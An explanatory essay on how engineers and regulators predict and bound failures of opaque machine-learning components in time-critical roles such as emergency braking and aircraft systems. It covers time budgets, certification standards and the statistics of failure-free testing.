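# Predicting and Bounding the Failures of Black-Box AI Models in Time-Critical Roles

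## Black-box models, time-critical roles and the two questions about failure

A machine-learning model is a black box if its users and assessors cannot work out, from what they know about it, how it will behave on untested inputs. A role is time-critical if an error causes harm before ordinary review could catch and correct it. Engineers now use black-box models in time-critical roles in cars, weapons and telecommunications networks, and as advisers to human operators. Mistakes in these roles can cause harm in anything from milliseconds to minutes. Review would come too late, so people have to predict failures before the system goes into service or contain them from outside the model.

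### A car that has to recognise a pedestrian

Automatic emergency braking is an everyday example. Sensors scan the road ahead, software predicts whether a collision is coming, and the car brakes if the driver has not. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, adopted a rule in 2024 that will require the system on new light vehicles. The rule requires cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

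Suppose a neural network detects the pedestrians. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure has adjusted these parameters over many labelled pictures until the output "pedestrian" appears mostly where a human annotator drew a box around one, without anyone writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

The network can miss a person who is there, or report one who is not and make the car brake hard for nothing. Regulators worry about both. NHTSA's November 2026 release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reported that cars of model year 2025 had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and asked for data on false braking. Land Line's *NHTSA*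 lists some triggers that truckers had already reported for heavy vehicles, such as the shadow of an overpass and a guardrail on a curve. These are failures of whole systems, and the sensors or brakes may have caused some of them, so they do not show how often a network was at fault.

### Two kinds of opacity

An outside assessor who wants to know which pedestrians the network will miss usually cannot examine its parameters, because the manufacturer will not share them. The assessor can still test the car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety does this on a track, which requires nothing from the manufacturer except the vehicle. In its ratings of cargo vans and heavy pickups, marginal and poor results were common, though at least one vehicle did well in each test (IIHS, 2026).

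Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this position black-box access, meaning that the auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the parameters, the intermediate values the network computes, and the gradients, which measure how the answer would change if an input or a parameter changed slightly. Outside-the-box access covers information such as the training methods, the data and the developer's own test findings. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor limited to queries will miss problems, because white-box access allows stronger attacks on the model and outside-the-box access helps the auditor decide what to test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum every auditor should have, because the answers show how the actual system behaves. However,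 they show this only for the inputs the auditor tried.

If the manufacturer hands over everything, the assessor can compute the network's output for any picture exactly and follow every multiplication along the way. But the assessor wants a statement about pictures that no camera has taken yet, and there are far too many to run through. A colour image of a million pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256 to the power of three million forms. A shortcut would require somebody to interpret the parameters in terms of legs, coats and headlights, and the parameters are not labelled that way. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence for a bear. No single number in such a network is labelled "snow", so an engineer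 with the full list of parameters could easily miss the problem.

So the second kind of opacity remains even when the first is removed. *How the machine thinks* makes much the same distinction, but with three categories: opacity from corporate or state secrecy, from technical illiteracy, and from the characteristics and scale of machine-learning algorithms themselves. A contract or a court order can end the secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for the illiteracy, but these remedies do little about the opacity that comes from the algorithms.

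Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its answers, are trying to make black-box models less opaque. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports real progress. Researchers have extracted features that humans can interpret, traced the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks, and changed a model's behaviour by intervening on its internals. The paper also finds that the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer is largely untested, and it recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Researchers are still some way from being able to derive from a network's parameters which pedestrians it will miss.

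### The time budget

The time budget is the time between an error and the point at which harm can no longer be avoided. Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second), and full braking on a dry road slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car needs about 25 metres to stop, so it can travel the other 15 metres, which takes 0.7 seconds, before braking becomes too late. If the network misses the pedestrian in the first image, any correction has to happen within those 0.7 seconds. At 30 mph the budget is 2.1 seconds.

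A safeguard works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time budget.

Suppose a radar check runs alongside the network. It needs 0.25 seconds to confirm an object, 0.05 seconds to overrule the network and 0.2 seconds to bring the brakes to full pressure. The total of 0.5 seconds fits within the budget, which already allows for the braking itself. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice the pedestrian and reach the pedal can act in time at 30 mph but not at 45 mph. NHTSA's tests also include a pedestrian crossing from behind an obstruction, a scenario the agency corrected in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). If the obstruction hides the pedestrian until the car is 30 metres away, the budget at 45 mph falls to about 0.2 seconds, which is too short for the radar check as well.

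Budgets in other roles differ by several orders of magnitude.

| Role | Example of an error | What closes the budget | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-network controller | Wrong setting sent to base stations | The next pass of the control loop | 10 milliseconds to 1 second |
| Car at 30 to 45 mph | Missed pedestrian 40 metres ahead | Last point at which full braking stops the car short | 0.7 to 2 seconds |
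| Airliner | Wrong command to descend steeply | Last height at which the crew can pull out | Seconds near the ground, perhaps a minute at cruising height |
| Missile warning | False report of an attack | Deadline for deciding whether to respond | Minutes, and under half an hour |

Only the first row rests on a published figure. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, describes a controller for mobile networks that runs third-party applications on a loop of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and notes that this leaves no time to explain a decision while the loop runs. The time budget can be longer than one pass of the loop, because a bad setting may take several passes to do harm, but a check that takes longer than one pass finishes after the instruction has gone out. The aircraft and missile figures are estimates from speed and distance. An airliner descending from 10,000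 metres at 100 metres a second hits the ground in 100 seconds, and the crew must start to pull out well before then. A missile that averages 6 kilometres a second covers 10,000 kilometres in about 28 minutes, and detecting it takes up some of that time.

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a model in operation and signals when the model's output should not be trusted. A fallback controller is a simpler, verified controller that takes over from the learned model. Ideally, the takeover leads to a safe state, which the system can enter and remain in without causing harm. A car stopped off the road is in a safe state, but one stopped on the road may not be. Land Line reports 18 complaints of false braking in certain Freightliner trucks, some of which came to a complete halt in the travel lane. An aircraft in flight has no safe state within reach and has to keep flying until it can land.

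### Prediction and bounding

Someone deciding whether to put the braking system on the road can ask when and how it will fail, which calls for a prediction. They can also ask for a bound, which is a limit on how often the system can fail or how much harm it can cause. A bound includes the assumptions behind it and, if it comes from data, a confidence level. People often confuse predictions with bounds, but it is possible to have either without the other.

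NHTSA's preliminary tests support the prediction that cars of that model year will do worse in the dark and at higher speeds, and drivers can respond by slowing down at night. The tests do not bound how many pedestrians these cars will hit per million miles, because that depends on how often people step out in front of them and on weaknesses the tests did not cover.

Aviation offers a good example of bounding a failure without predicting it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, exempts certain brake failures from the usual safety analysis because they can occur in such varied circumstances that the FAA sees no way to determine their outcome or frequency. A separate rule requires that no single failure more than doubles the aircraft's stopping distance, and the FAA accepts this as safe enough without analyzing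 when failures will occur. The same reasoning applies to learned models. A car that cannot exceed 20 mph hits with at most about a fifth of the energy it would have at 45 mph, whatever its neural network does, and an assessor can confirm this from parts of the car that engineers fully understand.

Bounding how often a model fails also doesn't require predicting individual failures. A long enough driving record can put an upper bound on how often a self-driving car fails to detect pedestrians without predicting the next failure, although establishing a low bound takes a very large amount of driving.

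A bound can also be easy to achieve and nearly worthless. An engineer could make the car brake at the faintest sign of a person. It would then miss fewer pedestrians but brake unnecessarily more often, endangering the drivers behind it. A useful bound must specify which failure it covers, and readers need to know what the designer gave up elsewhere to achieve it.

### Failure rates and the one-in-a-billion target

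A failure rate is the probability of a harmful error per hour, mile, decision or query, and the choice of unit matters. Suppose the braking network examines 20 images a second and gets one in a million wrong. At 72,000 images an hour, it makes an error about every 14 hours of driving, or every 420 miles at 30 mph. At 60 mph, the rate per hour stays the same but the rate per mile halves.

Most of those errors do no harm, because the next image arrives a twentieth of a second later. They do harm only if the network keeps missing the pedestrian until the time budget runs out, which at 45 mph in the example above means about 14 images in a row. These misses are not independent, because whatever hid the person in the first image, such as a dark coat or a low sun, is still there in the second. If they were independent, and the network missed a pedestrian in one image out of ten, the chance of 14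 straight misses would be one in a hundred trillion. The real chance is much higher. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a million cars run the same network, because they all share its weak spots. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components, or many copies of one system, fail at once for the same reason.

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. FAA guidance defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. For hazardous conditions, which are one level less severe, the target is one in ten million per flight hour.

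The one-in-a-billion figure is rougher than it looks. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority, working on Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. This set a combined limit for all such catastrophes of one in ten million per flight hour. Analysing every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion.

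The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA also cautions that the figures are guidelines for hazards that can be analyzed statistically, not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Above all, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, with narrow exceptions for physically implausible failures and extremely remote conditions. The one-in-a-billion figure normally comes from multiplying the probabilities of several separate failures. This assumes that the failures are independent, which the FAA warns may not be true in practice.

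Learned components fall far short of this standard. The National Academies conclude that today's components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because the statistics behind them give too little weight to rare events and nobody can guarantee that they will work equally well in all conditions. Rare-event estimation, a family of methods that estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe by ordinary sampling, is meant to close part of this gap.

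### Conditions, chance and ignorance

Every failure rate is specific to a set of conditions. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is approved to work, such as freeways by day in good weather for a self-driving car. A pedestrian detector's failure rate on sunlit suburban streets does not describe how it performs on an unlit road in rain, even if both settings are inside its operating domain.

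Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The National Academies trace it to three causes. First, the training data may have covered part of the domain poorly. Second, developers may have trained the model on simulated scenes, as they often do for situations too dangerous to stage, and real scenes look different. Third, the mix of common and rare cases may change. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so errors rise wherever the rare cases become common. For example, a detector that does badly with wheelchair users might have respectable average accuracy across a city but terrible accuracy outside a rehabilitation hospital.

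The last distinction is between random variation, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance, which they call epistemic uncertainty. More training images do not reduce random variation. A camera still cannot see a child behind a parked van, and sensor noise still blurs some images more than others, though a better sensor might reduce the noise. Ignorance comes from having too little data, so more data reduces it. The National Academies advise engineers to separate the two when they measure a component's errors, because the remedies differ.

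A bound on failures reflects both the random variation between encounters and the testers' uncertainty about the failure rate. A braking system that has met 100 pedestrians on a test track and braked for all of them has the same observed failure rate, zero, as one that has done so for 100,000. But a system that truly fails to brake for one pedestrian in 200 would get through 100 encounters without a failure about 60 per cent of the time, and through 100,000 practically never. The failure rate describes the random variation from one encounter to the next, while the confidence level attached to a bound describes how much the testers still do not know about that rate. That confidence level covers only the conditions they sampled, so even a long record without failures on a dry track is no evidence about how the system performs in snow.

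## What safety approval normally relies on, and what a learned model cannot supply

Regulators rarely approve a safety-critical system on test results alone. They also want evidence of how engineers built it: what they thought could go wrong, what they required of each part, and how they checked the parts against those requirements. Much of this evidence assumes that somebody can look inside the system and understand it.

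Aircraft software is the clearest example. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, as the way to show that software is fit to fly. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst failure an error could contribute to, which is catastrophic at level A, hazardous at level B, major at level C and minor at level D. Level E software has no effect on safety. The more severe the possible failure, the more evidence the standard requires. Suppose a small program has to warn the crew if the aircraft is close to the ground and its landing gear is still up.

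### Hazards and written requirements

Safety approval starts with hazard analysis. Engineers take each function and ask what would happen if it failed to act, or acted when it shouldn't. If a landing gear warning fails to sound, the plane could land on its belly, and a false warning could distract the crew during an approach. Engineers don't need to know how a function works internally to do this, so they can do it for a neural network too. For one that brakes a car for pedestrians, the hazards include missing a pedestrian and stopping needlessly.

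The difficulty starts with causes, which the National Academies include in this step. Engineers can name some reasons a network might miss a pedestrian, such as a dark coat or a low sun, but they can't tell whether their list is nearly complete.

Safety approval also relies on written requirements. A high-level requirement for the example might be: "The system shall sound the warning when height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down." Engineers then break this into low-level requirements, which have to be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. This process assumes that people can put the intended behaviour into words before anyone builds the system. For a neural network, they can do so only in the high-level requirements. An engineer can require a detector to find 999 in 1,000 pedestrians within 40 metres, but nobody can write the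 low-level requirement specifying which combinations of pixels are a pedestrian.

### The missing definition of a pedestrian

Software cannot check a picture against the definition "a person on foot", although a human reader understands it easily. An engineer might instead try "an upright shape between half a metre and two metres tall, with a head and two legs". This would miss a wheelchair user, a child sitting in the road and somebody carrying a mattress, and it would wrongly include shop-window dummies and the life-size figure in an advertisement on a bus. The engineer can add exceptions, but each one needs its own definition, such as what a wheelchair looks like from behind at night. Developers train networks to recognise pedestrians largely because nobody has managed to write the rules.

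Data takes the place of the definition. The National Academies describe the training examples as the specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and readings from the other sensors. Engineers have to assume that the network will respond sensibly to inputs between its examples. If the examples include people in dark coats by day and light coats by night, engineers have to hope that the network copes with dark coats by night. The labels can also be wrong. If annotators consistently overlook people half hidden by parked cars, the mistake becomes part of the specification, and a test that uses the same annotators' labels will count the network's misses as correct answers.

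Some networks can be checked against a conventional algorithm that does the same job. Collins Aerospace, for example, has built a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. In principle, engineers can run that algorithm on as many inputs as they like and compare the answers. No such reference exists for detecting pedestrians. Researchers can write down narrower properties, such as that a tiny change to an image must not change the answer, and prove them for some networks, but a network could satisfy all of these and still fail to detect wheelchair users.

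### Tracing requirements to code

DO-178C also requires engineers to link requirements and code in both directions, to show that the code implements every requirement and that every part of it is there for a reason. If a programmer had written a bear detector that looked for snow, a reviewer tracing that line of code would have found no requirement behind it.

This assumes that each piece of the software has an identifiable purpose. A network does not fit that assumption, because a single parameter may help detect legs in one picture and fence posts in another. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list this among the reasons conventional approval methods fail. They are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which want such components approved, so the three have no obvious motive to exaggerate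 the problem.

EASA's substitute is to trace the model's history, from raw data collection through the training runs to the version on the aircraft. This helps investigators determine whether a bad batch of labels caused an error. They can learn where a parameter came from, but they still won't know what it does.

### Why covering every neuron is not like covering every branch

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that never ran. If they find any, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own.

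Suppose the gear warning should sound when the aircraft is "low *and* gear up", but the programmer wrote "low *or* gear up". An engineer runs two tests, one with the aircraft low and the gear up, the other with the aircraft high and the gear down. The decision is correctly true in the first test and false in the second, so the program passes. The level A rule requires another test, with the aircraft low and the gear down. The faulty program sounds the warning when it should stay silent, and the engineer finds the mistake.

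A neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and, in a common design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The program that does this is a short loop, and a single picture runs every line of it. The same picture also takes both sides of the only branch, because some neurons' sums will be positive and others negative. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. That figure shows that the test ran all the code, but not how much it tested of the behaviour that matters, which depends on the parameters.

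An engineer could instead require tests that switch each neuron on and off. A toy network with two neurons shows why this doesn't help much. Each neuron receives a score from 0 to 1, one for how upright a shape is and the other for how much its lower half moves like legs. Each outputs the amount by which its score exceeds 0.5, or zero if it doesn't. The network reports a pedestrian if the two outputs add up to more than 0.4.

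- Somebody walking scores 1 and 1, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the network reports a pedestrian.
- An empty road scores 0 and 0, which gives 0, so it reports nothing.
- A lamp post scores 1 and 0, which gives 0.5, so the car brakes for a lamp post.

The two tests, a walker and an empty road, switch both neurons on and off and produce both answers, each correct. With a threshold of 0.4, the network also wrongly reports lamp posts. Raising the threshold to 0.6 stops this, but both versions pass the two tests with full coverage.

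This is the same "or" mistake. If there were only two neurons and both had names, an engineer could catch it by testing each one on its own, as at level A. The neurons in a real network have no names, and a thousand of them can form up to 2 to the power of 1,000 on-off patterns (a number with 302 digits), each applying a different formula to the picture. Ordinary programs also have too many paths to test, but a person wrote each decision in them for a reason that a reviewer can check, and a requirement gives the right answer for each test.

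### Failure modes

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each part of a system can fail, traces the effect of each failure through the system, and asks how anyone would notice it. For example, the altimeter that feeds the gear warning might go dead, drift, or stick at its last reading. If it sticks at 2,000 feet, the warning never sounds, so the designer might add a second altimeter and an alert when the two disagree.

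The method assumes that a part has a manageable number of ways to fail and that a failed part differs from a working one. A network that misses a pedestrian has the same parameters and performs the same arithmetic as when it detected the last one, so inspecting its parts would reveal no fault.

Engineers can still apply FMEA to the network's outputs. A detector can miss a person, report one who isn't there, put one in the wrong place or respond too late, and an engineer can make this list more or less complete. EASA asks applicants for such a list and the means of detecting each failure. With it, a designer can add a radar check against missed pedestrians without knowing why the network misses them. But engineers can't tell from the list how often each failure happens or what triggers it.

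### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies' study, which describes practice at the end of 2024, tries to quantify the shortfall. It compares a leading vision network's 97.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the 99.9999999 per cent expected of safety-critical systems. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

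The comparison is rough. One figure is per photograph and the other, in aviation, is per flight hour for a failure condition of a whole system. The 97.0 per cent also appears to be the score that Tan and Le reported in 2019 for a network called EfficientNet when the right label only had to be among its five best guesses. With one guess it scored about 84 per cent. But ImageNet has a thousand categories, including many breeds of dog, which a braking system doesn't need to tell apart. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to the safety of any particular car. The committee's conclusion still seems right, since it is hard to see how a vision network by itself could show an error rate near one in a billion.

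The committee wants engineers to design systems that meet the target even though the learned component does not. Engineers could add fault detection, or sensors such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) that work when the camera fails. They could also have the network output an estimate of its uncertainty, so that the car slows down when the network can't identify an object 100 metres ahead.

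The study also proposes a different way to write requirements. Developers would divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and specify how much training data each one needs and how that data must vary. They would require lower error rates where mistakes do more harm. A separate team would collect the data for checking the result. This is a sensible response to the missing specification because it gives assessors written requirements to check, but the list will cover only the scenarios its writers think of.

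The committee wants each learned component to have a detector for inputs unlike anything in its training data. It finds that such a detector is valid only if the training data vary in every important way in which new things will differ, which nobody can check before deployment. Even if developers vary the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles, the detector could still miss a vehicle that is strange in some other way. The committee therefore calls for a continuing loop in which developers find novelties in service, collect data on them and retrain. Each retraining produces a new network, and because training can change any parameter, the old test results do not automatically apply to it.

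Foundation models are very large models trained on immense data sets and then adapted to particular tasks. The committee also judges that their performance falls short of safety standards, partly because their scale makes it virtually impossible to trace an error to its source.

### What regulators ask for instead

None of the main approval regimes sets a numerical failure rate for the learned part.

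| Regime | Status in October 2026 | Failure rate for the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper (aviation) | Guidance since March 2024; consultation on a new draft closed in August 2026 | None fixed. The applicant estimates one if the system's safety assessment is numerical |
| FAA roadmap (aviation) | Published in 2024; the FAA approves case by case | None fixed. The applicant proposes the expected error and confidence |
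| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Published in 2022 | None fixed. The manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Published in December 2024 | None fixed. The manufacturer derives targets from the safety needs of the vehicle |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | None fixed. The provider chooses metrics and thresholds |

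EASA's approach, called learning assurance, extends the usual evidence about the development process to cover data and training. The applicant defines the operating domain, shows that the data represent it and that the labels are correct, trains the model on the ground, and tests it on data kept separate from the training set. The applicant then freezes the model and must show that moving it to the aircraft's computer hasn't changed its behaviour.

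The applicant also has to estimate how much worse the model will do on new inputs than on the data used to measure it. The concept paper calls the error on the available data the in-sample error and the error on new inputs the out-of-sample error. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. If a detector fails on 1 in 10,000 of the available images and the applicant can only show that the gap is no more than 1 in 1,000, the safety assessment has to assume 11 failures in 10,000, 10 of which come from uncertainty about the gap. These estimates depend on a good description of the operating domain, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) criticises EASA for giving developers no further guidance on how to write one.

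For now, EASA accepts learned components only at levels C and D, and does not let applicants claim a lower level on the grounds that the network is a small part of a larger system. This keeps learned components out of roles where an error could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. An international working group is writing a common standard, ED-324, whose first release has the same limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected that release in mid-2026 and reported that there was no agreement on guidance for levels A and B.

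EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal, to incorporate these into the regulations for each branch of aviation, was due in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). EASA (2026) did not include this second proposal in the recent work it listed for a conference of aviation regulators in September. The June 2026 draft of the concept paper extends the previous version to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August.

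The FAA has started from individual applications. Its first notable case was the Collins altitude adviser, which the company and the agency chose because it is a level D function and the pilot makes the decision. The choice also avoided much of the difficulty described above, because DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage at level D. The agreement shows that the FAA will accept a learned component, but it shows little about how one could be approved at level A.

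The two agencies disagree about what to examine. The FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the finished model. It wants applicants to state and demonstrate properties of the model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, and how much an output changes when the input changes slightly. For black-box models, I think the FAA has the better case, though its list doesn't specify how small the error has to be.

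ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard published in 2022, covers cases in which every part works as designed and the car still does something dangerous, such as when a network misses a pedestrian. It classifies situations as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. If a detector misses people in dark coats against a low sun, that is an unknown hazard until somebody discovers it. Once testing reveals it, a better camera or a lower speed limit may make the situation safe. The manufacturer then has to argue that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for learned components, including how to manage data sets and how to argue that the component is safe. Both are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

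Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life and to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The December 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act, including safety components in road traffic management, electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The two articles affect makers of cars and aircraft only indirectly, because the EU must take the articles into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules, as it did for aviation in NPA 2025-07.

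An "appropriate" level of accuracy could be almost anything. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority should set the acceptable failure probability and that developers should obtain a statistical certificate that their system meets it.

### Conventional software also escapes full analysis

A defender of learned models can object that nobody fully analyses ordinary software either. A program with 100 two-way decisions in a row can have 2 to the power of 100 paths, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, and EASA explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure and do not quantify software reliability. Regulators accept that developers who follow a recognised process have reduced the risk of a dangerous error far enough, and rely on the design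 of the whole system to contain the remaining risk. Requiring a neural network to prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate would therefore hold it to a standard that no flight-control program has had to meet.

Ordinary software has also failed on inputs that nobody anticipated. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a faulty unit had sent spikes of false data about the angle of the airflow, and the flight computers could not correctly process two such spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

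Process evidence is weaker for a network than for a program, although the objection is right about the numbers. After the Qantas accident, engineers could find the rule that had let the spikes through, see why it had failed and rewrite it. With a network, they could add similar cases to the training data, retrain and test again, but they could not see what else had changed by inspecting the network.

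A long service record also supports the belief that a good process leads to safe conventional software. Levy and Perl repeat a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software approved under DO-178. Whether that is true depends on how one counts the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were dangerous. Even so, the record covers decades of flying. Learning assurance has no comparable record yet, and EASA cites limited operating experience as one reason for keeping networks out of levels A and B.

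## How much failure-free testing can prove

Evidence about how engineers built a system counts for less when the system is a neural network, so test results have to count for more. Testing suits black-box models because testers only have to run the model and recognise a failure. The best possible result is a long run with no failures. A short calculation gives the failure rate that such a run can support, but the rates required in aviation are discouragingly hard to establish this way.

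### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian with probability p per encounter, and the encounters are independent. The car gets through one encounter without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100, the chance of getting through 100 encounters without a failure is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, and the chance of getting through 300 is 4.9 per cent.

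For a bound with 95 per cent confidence, testers find the p at which a clean run would have had a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

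*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95 per cent figure means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free run of that length would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor has to start with an opinion about the rate.

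Good systems can also fail the test. A car whose failure rate is right at the limit of one in 100 encounters has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 300-encounter test. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. Testers can plan to allow one failure instead of none, but they then need 4.7/p trials.

If engineers repair the system after a failure, the count of failure-free tests may have to restart. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) recommends conservatively treating a repaired program as a new one, because there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce its reliability. The same caution applies to a retrained network.

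### What counts as a trial

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) warns against simply putting operating hours into the formula. The trials have to be independent, and successive images of the same pedestrian are not. An hour of video may contain 72,000 images, but if it shows only 30 pedestrians, it provides closer to 30 trials.

Testers also have to notice every failure. If they notice only half, a clean record of 300 encounters supports a bound of 2 per cent instead of 1. Finally, each kind of input has to come up as often in testing as it will in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, because a single new input can cause failures that never appeared in testing. Such a match is very hard to ensure for a car on public roads.

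### Three billion hours

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets aviation's target of at most one failure per billion hours, testers need 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine running day and night about 342,000 years, or a thousand machines about 342 years.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Observing even the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. They noted that cost rarely allows testing more than ten copies.

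They also checked whether engineers could avoid the long wait by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the rarest bugs take the longest to find.

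Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but it helps less when the redundant parts tend to fail together. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

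Testing cannot justify the assumption of independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. If engineers concluded from this that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. They could make the same mistake with several neural networks, especially if developers trained them on similar pictures.

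Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, the wait for the first failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli thought few real-time systems would qualify. Flight control, for example, handles ten or more inputs a second.

### Starting from ignorance

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something an observer has beliefs about and updates those beliefs as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion, they derived a simple formula. After a system has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

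T / (T + t)

A system with 1,000 failure-free hours therefore has an even chance of completing another 1,000 without failure, and about one chance in a million of completing a billion. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of completing a billion more. Testers can reach high confidence sooner only if they were already confident before testing. For example, to conclude from 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million, they must have believed roughly that before they began.

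Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to the process evidence that regulators use. Suppose a development method has produced n systems and all of them met their target. An observer who began with no opinion about the method should expect the next system to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh system misses its target.

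They did not think the target itself was excessive. At one failure in a billion hours, they estimated about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Where testing is enough

Testing works well for modest reliability targets, particularly in systems that act only on demand. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computer system that must shut down the reactor in an emergency. According to Littlewood, testers need about 4,600 failure-free demands to show with 99 per cent confidence that such a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Researchers ran a test of that size on the Sizewell software after the system was licensed.

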